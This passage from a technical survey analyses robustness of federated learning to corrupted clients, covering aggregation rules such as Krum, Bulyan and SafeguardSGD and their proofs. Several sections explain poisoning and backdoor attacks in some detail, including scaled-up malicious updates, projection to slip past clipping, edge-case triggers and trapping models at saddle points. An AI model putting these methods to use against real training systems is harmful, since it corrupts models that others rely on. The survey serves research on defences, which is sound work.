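$$\frac{N R^{6h+2}}{(\lambda_0-\mu)^2}$$

up to logarithms. Choosing R large enough to contain the whole path turns this into N/(μ^{6h+2}(λ₀ − μ)²), and gradient descent then reaches zero loss at a linear rate. The dependence on R is very steep. With two hidden layers, doubling the radius multiplies the required width by 16,384.

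The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, although Liu and colleagues expect it to hold for ReLU too. It also depends on the loss being squared error. For the logistic loss log(1 + e^{−θ}), the gradient is about the same size as the loss when the loss is small, so the ratio of the squared gradient to the loss goes to zero and no fixed μ works.

Several papers apply tangent kernels to federated training. *Factor-Assisted Federated Learning for Personalized Optimization with Heterogeneous Data* (2023) calls the technique common and cites FL-NTK (Huang et al., 2021) as an example. FL-NTK proves that federated averaging with local steps converges for two-layer ReLU networks with a fixed output layer. *Fed-ensemble* (2021) studies regression with multi-layer networks. It shows that the training loss converges and derives the model that training approaches.

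*Neural Tangent Kernel Empowered Federated Learning* (2021) states a width explicitly. In its scheme, clients send the output gradients for individual examples instead of a single loss gradient, and the server computes the update from them. For N examples in a round and a smallest kernel eigenvalue λ, the theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the width is at least of order

$$\frac{N^2}{\lambda^2}\,\ln\frac{N^2}{\delta}$$

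For inputs of length 1, λ is at most about ½. With 5,000 examples, N²/λ² is then at least about 100 million, before counting the logarithm and the unstated constant. No one trains hidden layers anywhere near this wide.

Li and colleagues do not require smoothness in their theory of federated averaging, but they assume a PL-type inequality instead of deriving it from the network's width. None of these federated theorems covers corrupted clients.

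### Why extra width does not provide robustness

A wide network fits all honest data, so G is zero, but the kernel condition forces B to be large. The two results therefore cannot be combined to show that the floor vanishes.

If the smallest eigenvalue is positive, the network can change its output on any one example without changing its outputs on the others. The region around the start therefore contains models that fit the data of every honest client except one. At such a model, only one honest gradient is nonzero, and the spread of the honest gradients is *n* − *f* − 1 times the squared length of their average. If G = 0, B² must then be at least *n* − *f* − 1. Since κ is at least *f*/(*n* − 2*f*), κB² is at least 1 whenever there is an attacker, so the theorem's condition cannot hold throughout the region.

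A better proof would not help, because attackers can stop training at a model that fits every honest client except one. If they send zeros, the server receives at least *n* − *f* zero vectors, and by the definition of κ, any rule with a finite κ must then output zero. The model therefore never learns the last client's data.

Some aggregation rules fail even without attackers. Suppose there are five clients and five parameters, and client *i* has the loss ½(θᵢ − 1)². The model θ = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) minimizes every client's loss. If training starts at zero, the server receives one gradient of −1 and four of zero for each parameter. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean with *f* = 1 are both zero, so the model never moves. Plain averaging would reach the solution.

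Real clients' data overlap more than this. A network that has learned to classify most clients' photographs will usually do fairly well on the remaining clients' too. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are corrupted and the model fits 80 of the 90 honest clients exactly. If the attackers send zeros, training stops with an honest loss equal to one ninth of the average loss on the other ten honest clients. The model has learned nothing further from those ten, so their loss is much like a test loss on unseen clients. The floor therefore depends on how well the network generalises from one client to another, which cannot be inferred from a proof that it can fit any set of labels.

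The toy network with inputs 1 and 2 avoids the problem because its clients are redundant, meaning that any one of them is enough to determine that uv should be 1. The smallest eigenvalue of its 2 × 2 kernel is zero, so the network could not fit arbitrary targets, but it satisfies the PL condition here because the targets are consistent. Robustness requires this redundancy, and widening the network does not create it.

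### Leaving the region around the start

The proof for wide networks also requires the model to stay within the distance R. When G = 0 and κB² < 1 along the path, attackers cannot push the model arbitrarily far, because their influence shrinks with the honest gradient. Repeating the path-length calculation with the poisoned gradient multiplies the bound on the path length by 1/(1 − √κ·B). If √κ·B is ½, the bound doubles, which for two hidden layers again raises the required width by a factor of 16,384.

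If G is positive, there may be no such limit. The attackers can keep adding an error of up to √κ·G, even after the model has reached a minimum. The PL condition does not prevent the model from drifting along the set of minimisers, so these errors can add up, as they did when the attackers in the previous section moved the toy network along its valley. After enough rounds, the model can leave the region where the proof applies.

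The starting point of training also matters. If the toy network starts at u = v = 0.1, its gradient has length 0.14, so attackers who can shift the aggregated gradient by up to 0.15 can cancel it and hold the loss at 0.49 forever. If the network starts at u = v = 1, the same attackers can raise the loss only to about 0.006, provided the steps are small enough.

Practical networks often leave the near-linear region even without an attack. In the VGG experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the largest curvature rose more than 350-fold during training, while the wide-network proofs rely on a kernel that hardly changes. Liu and colleagues point out that convergence can still be fast when the kernel changes, as long as its smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero. They conjecture that many large systems behave as if they could fit all their data, up to the point where training is stopped early.

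Testing this on an attacked network would be hard. The full kernel for CIFAR-10, with its 50,000 training images and 10 classes, has 250 billion entries, and a server in federated learning does not have the images. There appears to be no published theorem that proves or refutes robustness to poisoning for wide networks in this regime.

### Fitting the poisoned data as well

A network that can fit all honest data can usually fit falsified data too. *Fit without fear* (2021) notes that practitioners can often easily train neural networks to fit arbitrary data. If corrupted clients follow the procedure but train on wrong labels, plain averaging may therefore bring the loss on all clients, including the honest ones, to zero. The honest loss then has no error floor, even without a robust aggregation rule, but the model has also learned all the wrong labels the attackers wanted it to learn.

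Even in a linear model with two parameters, corrupted clients can change the model's predictions without raising the honest loss. Suppose every honest client holds an example with features (1, 0) and label 1, and every corrupted client holds one with features (0.6, 0.8) and label −1. Starting from zero, plain averaging converges to θ = (1, −2), which fits both examples exactly. Without the corrupted clients, training would converge to (1, 0), which predicts 0.6 for the features (0.6, 0.8) instead of −1. Both models have zero honest loss.

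A robust rule would prevent the damage here. The honest clients all send the same gradient, so any rule with a finite κ returns that gradient and training ends at (1, 0). But a bound on the honest training loss doesn't reflect this advantage, because plain averaging also brings that loss to zero.

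## What does a small gradient say about the trained model?

A small gradient means only that the honest loss is nearly flat around the model. For smooth non-convex losses, the theorems guarantee a gradient of about √κ·G at some point in training. A model can satisfy this guarantee and still be near a saddle point, sit at a minimum with a high loss, or contain a backdoor.

### How attackers hold a model near a saddle point

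At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but the loss curves downward in at least one direction. Ordinary noise is usually enough to move the model away from the saddle. Suppose the loss near the origin is ½x² − ½y². Each gradient step with step size γ multiplies y by 1 + γ, so with γ = 0.1 a chance displacement of 0.001 in y grows to about 1 in 73 rounds.

*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* shows how attackers can keep a model near a saddle point. The honest gradient along y is −y. If the aggregation rule allows an error of up to Δ, attackers can cancel that gradient whenever y lies between −Δ and Δ, and y then never changes. The server could try to escape by moving the model to a random point in a disc of radius *r* around the saddle. With Δ = 0.1, the attackers can trap the model every time if *r* is 0.1, 61% of the time if *r* is 0.2, and 13%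 of the time if *r* is 1.

The loss at a point with a small gradient may be far from its minimum. In the previous section, attackers held the toy network with loss ½(uv − 1)² near the saddle point u = v = 0, at a loss of 0.49. Without the attackers, the loss would have fallen to zero.

### ByzantinePGD

The remedy in the same paper, ByzantinePGD, uses random displacements large enough to leave the region that attackers control:

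1. The server takes ordinary steps of size 1/L until the aggregated gradient is no longer than 3Δ.
2. It moves the model by a random vector and trains for a limited number of rounds from there.
3. If the model travels far enough, the server concludes that it has escaped a saddle point and returns to step 1. Otherwise it repeats step 2 from the original point, and after several failures it outputs that point.

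Repeating the displacement makes it unlikely that every attempt lands in the trap. In the example with *r* = 1, the chance that three independent displacements all do so is about 0.2%.

The theorem assumes that the honest loss is L-smooth, that its curvature changes at most ρ times as fast as the parameters, and that the aggregated gradient is never wrong by more than Δ. The attackers may know everything except the server's future random numbers. With high probability, the output then has a gradient of at most 4Δ and no curvature below

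$$-1900\,(\sqrt{\rho}+L)\,\Delta^{2/5}d^{1/5}\ln\frac{10}{\Delta}$$

where *d* is the number of parameters. The number of rounds grows like 1/Δ², up to logarithms, which is what gradient descent needs for a small gradient alone.

For a large network, this guarantee adds nothing to what smoothness already implies. If L and ρ are both 1, smoothness alone keeps the curvature at −1 or above. With a million parameters and Δ = 0.001, the factor Δ^{2/5}d^{1/5} equals 1, so the bound rules out nothing more, even before multiplying by the constant. With the constant, even a one-parameter model would need a Δ below about 2 × 10⁻¹³ for the bound to improve on smoothness. The proof isn't designed to keep the constant small, so a more careful proof might give a much stronger bound.

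However, the paper also proves that no algorithm working from gradients with an error of Δ can guarantee a curvature above −½√Δ. With Δ = 0.01, no such algorithm can guarantee escape from every saddle point with a curvature of −0.05. When honest clients hold different kinds of data, this limit on the curvature remains, as does the floor on the gradient.

### SafeguardSGD

A server that tracks individual clients can do better if the clients' data are alike. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) proposes SafeguardSGD, in which the server adds up each client's gradients over a short window and a long one. It excludes any client whose sum strays too far from those of the majority, averages the remaining clients' gradients, and adds a little random noise to escape saddle points. Over T rounds, a constant shift adds up in proportion to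 T, while the noise in honest clients' gradients adds up only to about √T, so an attacker has to keep the shift very small to avoid exclusion.

Their theorem requires fewer than half the clients to be corrupted, a smooth loss with smoothly changing curvature, and honest gradients that all estimate the same true gradient with bounded noise. For any small ε, at least a constant fraction of the rounds then have a gradient of at most ε and no curvature below −√ε. There is no error floor. The number of rounds needed is, up to logarithms and with the smoothness and noise constants set to 1,

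$$\left(\frac{f^2}{n^2}+\frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{d\,\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}_*\big)}{\varepsilon^4}$$

With 100 clients, 10 attackers double this number and 40 attackers multiply it by 17. The bound for reaching a small gradient doesn't include the factor *d*, the number of parameters, so for a network with a million parameters, the bound for avoiding saddle points is a million times larger.

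The assumption about honest gradients is the hardest to meet in federated learning. If one hospital's gradients differ persistently from the others' because it treats different patients, the sum of its gradients also moves away from the others' sums in proportion to T, and the server may exclude it as an attacker. The method also needs every client to report in every round.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with ten clients. Training on only the honest clients' gradients gave 91.7% accuracy. The table gives test accuracies in percent with four corrupted clients, except for Krum, which was tested with three because four exceed its tolerance. In the variance attack, the corrupted clients shift the mean by 0.3 standard deviations, following Baruch and colleagues. In the last row, they send the gradient multiplied by -0.6, a factor chosen to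 stay just below SafeguardSGD's thresholds.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 91.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 22.4 |
| Reversed gradient | 92.1 | 22.0 | 59.7 | 70.9 |
| Changed labels | 92.4 | 31.9 | 83.1 | 83.5 |
| Old gradients | 91.4 | 29.4 | 74.4 | 79.3 |
| Reversed, × 0.6 | 89.3 | 21.4 | 23.1 | 28.7 |

On CIFAR-100, the last attack cut SafeguardSGD's accuracy to 60%, compared with 68% under the variance attack. These are strong results, but setting the thresholds required a trial run on a client known to be honest. The experiments also measured accuracy, not curvature, so it is unclear whether the other rules failed because of saddle points or because attackers pushed the model toward worse parameters.

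### How high dimension helps attackers reach a poor minimum

Even a true local minimum may have a high loss. In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) argue that attackers can steer training to such a minimum while every convergence guarantee holds. They argue this is possible because many robust rules rely on an update's distance from the others, which in high dimension is a poor measure of how much any single parameter differs.

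Suppose a model has a million parameters, and each honest gradient differs from the honest mean by about 0.001 in every parameter. Its distance from the mean is then about 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1. An attacker can send the honest mean with a single parameter changed by 1. This vector is no farther from the mean than an honest gradient, but in that parameter it deviates a thousand times as much. The largest change an attacker can make to one parameter this way grows like √*d*, where *d* is the number of parameters. If 10 of 100 clients all send this vector, Krum selects it, because each copy has nine neighbours at distance zero and is no farther from the honest vectors than they are from each other.

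A shift of this size can carry the model out of a good minimum. Let the loss in the targeted parameter be

$$\tfrac14(\theta^2-1)^2-0.1\,\theta$$

This loss has a good minimum near θ = 1.05 and a poor one near θ = −0.95, where the loss is 0.2 higher. To reach the poor minimum from the good one, the model has to climb a slope of at most 0.49. If attackers shift the gradient by 1 in every round and γ is 0.1, the model passes the peak between them after 18 rounds. The attackers can then stop, and ordinary training takes the model to the poor minimum. The honest gradient is zero there, which is consistent with the theorem. On a strongly convex loss, the model would have returned to the original minimum once the attack stopped.

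El Mhamdi and colleagues built an attack on this principle and found that it severely damaged existing robust rules on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Bulyan

Their remedy, Bulyan, adds a check on each parameter. According to *FedGraM* (2025), a later paper on defences, the server first uses a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select *n* − 2*f* of the updates. For each parameter, it then finds the median of the selected values and averages the *n* − 4*f* values closest to that median. At most *f* of the selected updates can come from attackers, so honest values are in the majority for every parameter. In the example above, Bulyan would ignore the value of 1 because it would be far from the median. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this reduces the attackers' leeway in each parameter from order √*d* to order 1/√*d*.

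The drawbacks are a lower tolerance for attackers and more noise. Bulyan needs *n* ≥ 4*f* + 3, so 100 clients can include at most 24 attackers. At that limit, the server averages only four values per parameter, so clients need larger batches to reduce the noise.

Bulyan also inherits the weakness of Krum's convergence proof, which requires the noise in honest gradients to be small relative to their mean. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives both rules the same condition, with the constant

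$$\sqrt{2h+2f\cdot\frac{h-2+f(h-1)}{h-f-2}}$$

where *h* = *n* − *f* is the number of honest clients. For 10 attackers among 100 clients this is about 21, so the noise has to be less than a twenty-first of the length of the mean gradient. Near a stationary point the mean gradient vanishes while minibatch noise does not, and the condition fails exactly where the theorem is supposed to take the model.

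Limiting each parameter does not limit the total error either. An attacker who shifts all million parameters by 0.001 produces an error of length 1, as large as before, while each value looks normal. The attack by Baruch and colleagues got past Bulyan this way and cut the model's accuracy by about half. A different attack, from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), used 20 corrupted clients out of 100. It raised the error rate of a digit classifier protected by Bulyan by 165% when the corrupted clients knew the honest updates, and by around 150% when they knew less. Bulyan failed to contain the damage even though the classifier was a logistic regression, whose convex loss has no poor minimum to steer the model into.

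Iterative filtering, another rule analysed for use with ByzantinePGD, limits the total error directly. It repeatedly removes updates that stand out from the rest, and requires *f* to be at most *n*/4. With *m* examples per client and identically distributed data, its error is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{nm}}+\sqrt{\frac{d}{nm}}$$

The term with *f* no longer depends on *d*. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is 0.32/√*m* with 10% of clients corrupted and a million parameters, compared with 100/√*m* for the coordinate-wise median.

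*Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) presents an attack on practical versions of aggregation rules that have bounds of this kind. The attack almost completely destroyed the models' performance, while earlier attacks with the same goal had little effect. The proofs may well be right about the rules as stated, but the versions that are practical to run on a large network evidently differ from those rules.

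### Why a backdoor barely affects the honest loss

A model with a backdoor can reach the best minimum and still do what the attacker wants. The honest loss weights each kind of input by how often it occurs in the honest clients' data. Suppose these clients hold a million images, ten of which show the attacker's trigger. If the model misclassifies all ten with a loss of 5 each, the honest loss rises by 0.00005. If each of the ten gradients has length 20, together they add at most 0.0002 to the honest gradient. Any realistic error floor would hide both changes.

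This also holds for convex losses. Take the two-parameter linear model from the previous section, where every honest client holds the features (1, 0), but let the labels vary slightly around 1. Add a penalty of 0.0005‖θ‖² to make the loss strongly convex. The honest minimiser is still about (1, 0), which predicts 0.6 for the features (0.6, 0.8). Because the honest gradients now differ, a rule that limits only the length of the error might allow an error of length 0.002. Attackers can direct all of it at the second parameter, which only the penalty constrains. That parameter eventually settles at −2, which changes the prediction for (0.6, 0.8) to −1 and raises the honest loss, including the penalty, by 0.002.

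The bound Δ/μ from the convex theory holds here with equality. It allows a large movement because μ is small in the directions that the honest data do not cover, and a backdoor uses those directions.

### Planting a backdoor

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed that an attacker needs little access when the server uses plain averaging. The attacker trains a model that does well on both the main task and the backdoor, then scales up its update so that averaging produces that model. This works especially well near the end of training, because the honest updates roughly cancel.

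Their CIFAR-10 experiment had 100 clients, ten of them active per round. The backdoor made the classifier mistake cars with a particular feature, such as a racing stripe, for birds, and only the attacker had training images with that feature. After one corrupted client took part in one round, the model misclassified nearly all such cars without losing accuracy on its main task. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 clients, an attacker who controlled eight of them could make the model suggest a chosen word half the time. Attackers who only falsified their data needed at least 50 times as many clients.

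The backdoor then faded unevenly as honest training went on. In the image classifier, its success rate dropped and later rose again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this partly to the non-convex loss. In their account, models close to the attacker's mostly lacked the backdoor, but further training tended to lead back to one that had it.

They also point out that robust aggregation rules are designed for "convergence (but not integrity)". Krum even helped the attacker, because it outputs a single client's update. If the attacker's update looks typical, Krum adopts it whole instead of averaging it with the others.

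The scaled-up update is unusually long, so an obvious defence is to clip updates that exceed a length limit. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* found that clipping stops attackers who ignore the limit, but the paper also describes attackers who stay within it by projecting their model back into the permitted range as they train.

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) combined that method with a better choice of inputs. Its "edge-case" backdoors target inputs that a model would normally classify correctly but that rarely occur in the data, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the attackers labelled as trucks. Honest clients have few such images, so their updates do little to correct the model. Wang and colleagues report that the attacks worked across image, handwriting and text tasks with only 0.5–1% of clients corrupted, and that they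 could get past clipping, added noise and Krum. Many convergence theorems allow nearly half the clients to be corrupted, so these attacks can succeed even when the share of corrupted clients is well within the theorems' limits.

They also prove that a model vulnerable to adversarial examples (inputs that a tiny change causes it to misclassify) is vulnerable to backdoors as well. A linear model shows the idea. If changing the input *x* by δ changes the output by ⟨θ, δ⟩, then changing the parameters by

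$$\frac{\langle\theta,\delta\rangle}{\|x\|^2}\,x$$

has the same effect on the output for *x*. The length of this change is at most ‖θ‖‖δ‖/‖x‖, so if a small δ is enough to fool the model, a small change to the parameters is too. The output for another input *z* moves in proportion to ⟨x, z⟩. An attacker who picks an *x* unlike the honest data therefore causes almost no side effects.

Wang and colleagues show that detecting a backdoor in a given model is NP-hard. This is a worst-case result, so detecting the backdoors people actually plant may be manageable. They do not claim that their attacks defeat every possible defence. Filtering out suspicious clients also removes honest clients with unusual data. Some defences instead certify individual predictions, which does not rely on the honest loss.

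More recent work has focused on making backdoors last. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack, Chameleon, whose backdoor remains effective after the attackers leave. It also cites a finding that backdoors with fixed triggers often fail because the shared model keeps changing. Under strong convexity, a backdoor would fade once the attackers left, but this could take a long time. In the linear example with γ = 0.5, the displacement of the second parameter halves only about every 1,400 rounds.

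## Does it matter whether the attacker corrupts data or updates?

Whether the attacker corrupts data or updates usually makes little difference to the training loss. On smooth losses, falsified data can force an error floor of the same order as arbitrary updates can. But if corrupted clients can change only the labels of their data, plain averaging can do better than a robust rule. Arbitrary updates can also harm a model's performance on new examples more than falsified data can, although the proof covers only convex losses.

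### Turning false gradients into false data

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that corrupting data and corrupting updates can produce the same final model. This holds even though a Byzantine client can watch training and choose a new update in every round, while a client that poisons its data has to fix its dataset in advance and then follow the training procedure. The theorem covers personalised federated learning with convex losses, and attacks in which the false gradient converges to a fixed vector.

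In personalised federated learning, each client *i* keeps its own model θᵢ, and a global model ρ ties these personal models together. Training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\rho-\theta_i\|^2$$

In each round, client *i* sends the gradient of its penalty with respect to ρ, which is 2λ(ρ − θᵢ), and the server updates ρ by taking a step in the direction opposite the sum of these gradients. A very large λ forces the personal models together, which gives ordinary federated learning. Each ℒᵢ is a sum over the client's examples, so the more data a client has, the more its own data influences its model relative to the penalty. The theorem assumes that a client with enough consistent data recovers the model that generated its labels, whatever data the other clients have. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove this property for linear and logistic regression.

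The conversion from false gradients to false data has three steps:

1. Take a gradient attack that has brought ρ to the attacker's target, with the attacker's message settled at some vector *g*.
2. Solve 2λ(ρ − *a*) = *g* for *a*. A client whose personal model is *a* would send exactly *g* by following the procedure.
3. Label many inputs with the model *a* and train on them. The client's personal model approaches *a*, and ρ approaches the target.

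Suppose the four honest clients from the toy case, with the numbers 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, hold so much data that their personal models stay at those values. A fifth client wants ρ to be 3. At ρ = 3 the honest gradients add up to 16λ, so the false gradient has to settle at −16λ, and *a* is 11. If the fifth client trains on data that consistently point to 11, the average of the five personal models is 3.

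Step 2 relies on convexity. With *a* in place of *g*, the gradients cancel at the target, but only convexity guarantees that such a point minimises the total loss. A separate result requires smoothness and shows that the global model converges whenever the attacker's message does. That result also requires a small constant step size, and clients must fully re-optimise their personal models in every round.

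The theorem does not cover deep networks because many parameter settings give the same outputs, so no amount of data can determine a single "preferred" setting. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest fixing the earlier layers and applying the theory only to the last one. The attacker then has to produce inputs that the fixed layers map to whatever features the attack requires.

They tested a linear classifier on MNIST digits with ten honest clients, who held 6,000 images each, and one attacker, who wanted the global model to label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attack worked both with false gradients and with only 2,000 false examples. The examples were random images rather than digits, adjusted to lie near the boundary between classes, where labels are most informative about the model. For linear regression a single example is enough, but its features have to grow in proportion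 to *n* and its label in proportion to *n*², so a simple check for outliers could catch it.

The squared penalty makes the global model a plain average of the personal models, which is why one client could do so much damage. When Farhadkhani and colleagues used the unsquared distance instead, no message could have a norm above λ, and the gradient attack failed. The equivalence between data poisoning and gradient attacks also holds for that penalty, so false data could do no better.

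Impossibility proofs for false gradients now also apply to false data. Farhadkhani and colleagues derive two such results for algorithms that try to return the average of the honest clients' preferred models. No algorithm can give a guarantee once *f* reaches *n*/2, the usual breakdown point. For smaller *f*, no algorithm can guarantee an error below *f*/(*n* − *f*) times the largest distance between two honest clients' preferred models.

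The earlier example of four zeros and a one shows where this fraction comes from. With *n* − *f* clients at 0 and *f* at 1, the algorithm has to return 0 in case the clients at 1 are the corrupted ones. But if the corrupted clients are among those at 0, the honest average is *f*/(*n* − *f*), and the algorithm is off by that amount. With 10 corrupted clients out of 100, that error is one ninth of the distance between the honest models.

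### Falsified data force the same error floor

Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) compare the best guarantees any method can give against each threat. They assume that the losses are smooth and satisfy the PL condition with constant μ, which does not require convexity, and that the spread of the honest gradients is at most G² everywhere (ζ² in the paper's notation).

The lower bound again relies on two situations that the server cannot tell apart. Let every client have the loss (μ/2)(θ − x)², with x = 0 for *n* − *f* clients and x = D for the other *f*. The distance D is (G/μ)√(*n*/*f*), about the largest that the limit on the spread allows. If the clients at D are corrupted, the honest loss is lowest at 0. If *f* of the clients at 0 are corrupted, it is lowest at D*f*/(*n* − *f*). Whatever model the server returns is at least half that distance from the right answer in one of the two cases,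 so its loss exceeds the minimum by at least

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\left(\frac{Df}{2(n-f)}\right)^2=\frac{nf}{8(n-f)^2}\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu}$$

This is of order (*f*/*n*)G²/μ. With 10 corrupted clients out of 100, it is 0.015G²/μ, almost the same as the 0.016G²/μ that Allouah and colleagues prove for arbitrary updates, even though every client in this example sends the true gradient of the data it holds.

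The example can also be used to compare the two threats for smooth losses without assuming the PL condition. On a quadratic, the squared gradient is 2μ times the loss gap, so falsified data can keep it at order (*f*/*n*)G² for any μ. By the descent lemma, which doesn't require convexity, a robust rule brings the squared gradient down to κG² even against arbitrary updates. For the trimmed mean, κ is of order *f*/*n* as long as *f* is well below *n*/2. So for reaching a stationary point, the two threats differ by at most a constant factor.

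Corrupted clients also slow training when gradients are noisy. If each client computes its gradient from one new example per round, with noise variance σ², getting within ε of the floor takes at least on the order of

$$\frac{1+f}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu\varepsilon}+\frac{L}{\mu}\ln\frac{Q_0}{\varepsilon}$$

rounds, where Q₀ is the loss gap at the start. Among 100 clients, 10 that falsify their data multiply the noise term by 11. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that the trimmed mean with client momentum and shrinking steps reaches a floor of the same order against arbitrary updates. Its noise term is larger by a factor of L/μ, which could easily be 100. They conjecture that this factor is unavoidable for PL losses, but their lower bound uses a quadratic with L = μ and so cannot show it.

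They also consider attackers who can falsify part of every client's data. If *f* clients are fully corrupted and *b* of the *m* examples at every client are false, the best achievable error is of order

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu}+\frac{b}{m}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

Here σ² measures how much gradients differ between examples at the same client. An attacker who can falsify 10% of all data therefore does damage of order 0.1G²/μ by taking over 10% of the clients, and 0.1σ²/μ by spreading the false examples evenly. Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that taking over whole clients is worse in practice, because data often differ greatly between clients. That holds only if data differ more between clients than within them. If every client holds a similar mix of very different examples, spreading the false data does more harm.

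### When plain averaging beats the robust rules

Falsified data can defeat plain averaging because nothing limits how far a false example can pull the average, as with the toy attacker who claimed the number 100. Many real attackers have less freedom. For example, someone who marks spam as legitimate email changes the label but not the message. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies this narrower threat and finds that plain averaging can be the better choice.

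They assume that the honest loss is L-smooth and bounded below, that gradient noise has variance at most σ² at both honest and corrupted clients, and that every honest client's gradient is within ξ of the honest average. They do not assume convexity. Their distinctive assumption is that every corrupted client's gradient is within some distance A of the honest average.

With exact gradients, the effect on plain averaging takes one line to work out. The average over all clients equals the honest average plus *f*/*n* times the difference between the corrupted clients' average and the honest one, so its error is at most (*f*/*n*)A. By the descent lemma, the squared gradient then falls to at most

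$$\left(\frac{f}{n}\right)^2A^2$$

compared with κG² for a robust rule. With one corrupted client out of ten, these bounds are 0.01A² and, for the trimmed mean's proven κ, 0.84G². Averaging has the better guarantee as long as A is below about 9G.

An example with ten clients shows that averaging can also actually perform better. Let each client have the loss ½(θ − y)², where the label y is either 1 or −1. Five honest clients have the label 1 and four have −1, so the average honest loss is lowest at θ ≈ 0.11. The tenth client changes its label to 1.

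| Rule | Final model | Distance from 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The robust rules do worse because they discount values that differ from the majority, even when those values come from honest clients. If all nine honest clients had the label 1 and the tenth client had −1, the median and the trimmed mean would be exactly right, while the plain average would be 0.8. The MNIST experiment by Yin and colleagues was close to this case because its clients all had the same kind of data, and there the robust rules did better than averaging.

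Peng and colleagues prove that when honest clients differ enough, averaging is order-optimal, meaning that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The zeros-and-ones argument shows why. If the two groups' gradients are a distance D apart, the server cannot avoid an error of about *f*D/(2*n*). The attacker can use any D up to A, provided that honest clients might plausibly be that far apart too. So if ξ is at least as large as A, the unavoidable error is about half the error bound that averaging guarantees.

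This is consistent with the lower bound of order (*f*/*n*)G², which is larger than (*f*/*n*)²G² when attackers are few. In that example, the corrupted clients' gradients lie G√(*n*/*f*) from the honest ones, and setting A to that distance makes the bound for plain averaging (*f*/*n*)G² as well. Robust rules are needed when falsified data can move gradients arbitrarily far from the honest ones, but the assumption about A excludes those cases.

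Whether a limit exists depends on the model. In softmax regression, the many-class version of logistic regression, the gradient from one example is at most √2 times as long as its feature vector, whatever the label. Peng and colleagues use this kind of bound to prove that a finite A exists. For neural networks they rely on experiments, in which the corrupted gradients stayed within a limited distance during training. Even the toy network with loss ½(uv − 1)² has no such limit that holds for all parameters, because changing the target shifts the gradient by an amount that grows without limit along the valley.

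Their experiments corrupted up to 10% of the clients and found averaging superior under label poisoning when clients' data differed strongly. LFighter, a defence against label poisoning that discards small, dense clusters of gradients, also lost accuracy as the clients' data became more different. *Back to the Drawing Board* had already found plain averaging robust in realistic deployments, but with fewer than 0.1% of clients corrupted. An operator who uses averaging has to be sure that clients cannot do anything worse than change labels.

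### How one training example can change the model

None of these results isolates the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's loss on its training examples and its loss on new ones. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gap can depend on the type of attack.

Their tool is uniform stability. Train once on honest data S and once on honest data S′ that differ from S in a single example, and write 𝒜(S) and 𝒜(S′) for the resulting models. The algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if, for every such pair,

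$$\sup_{z}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\mathcal{A}(S);z)-\ell(\mathcal{A}(S');z)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

where *z* ranges over all possible test examples and ℓ is the loss on one example. A smaller ε means a more stable algorithm. The expected generalisation gap is at most ε, because a model that hardly depends on any one example cannot fit its training examples much better than new ones.

Boudou and colleagues analyse a server that uses a rule called SMEA. It considers every group of *n* − *f* updates, finds the group that varies least in its most variable direction, and returns that group's average. They assume that the loss on every example is smooth and convex, with a gradient no longer than C. Under data poisoning, after T rounds with *m* examples per client, ε is at most

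$$2\gamma C^2T\left(\frac{f}{n-f}+\frac{1}{(n-f)m}\right)$$

and a matching example shows that this is tight up to a constant. Without attackers, only the second term remains, and it shrinks as clients collect more data. Under arbitrary updates with *f* at least *n*/3, the first term becomes at least of order √(*f*/(*n* − 2*f*)).

The table compares the two for 15 clients. Its values are in multiples of γC²T and omit the term that shrinks with *m*. The last two columns include the constants from the proofs.

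| Corrupted | *f*/(*n* − *f*) | √(*f*/(*n* − 2*f*)) | False data, at most | Arbitrary updates, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 2.65 | 1.75 | 2.32 |

If constants are ignored, arbitrary updates look two to three times as harmful as corrupted data. With the constants included, the proven ratio is 1.5 for five corrupted clients and 1.3 for seven. The ratio becomes large only when there are many clients and nearly half of them are corrupted, in which case it grows like √*n*.

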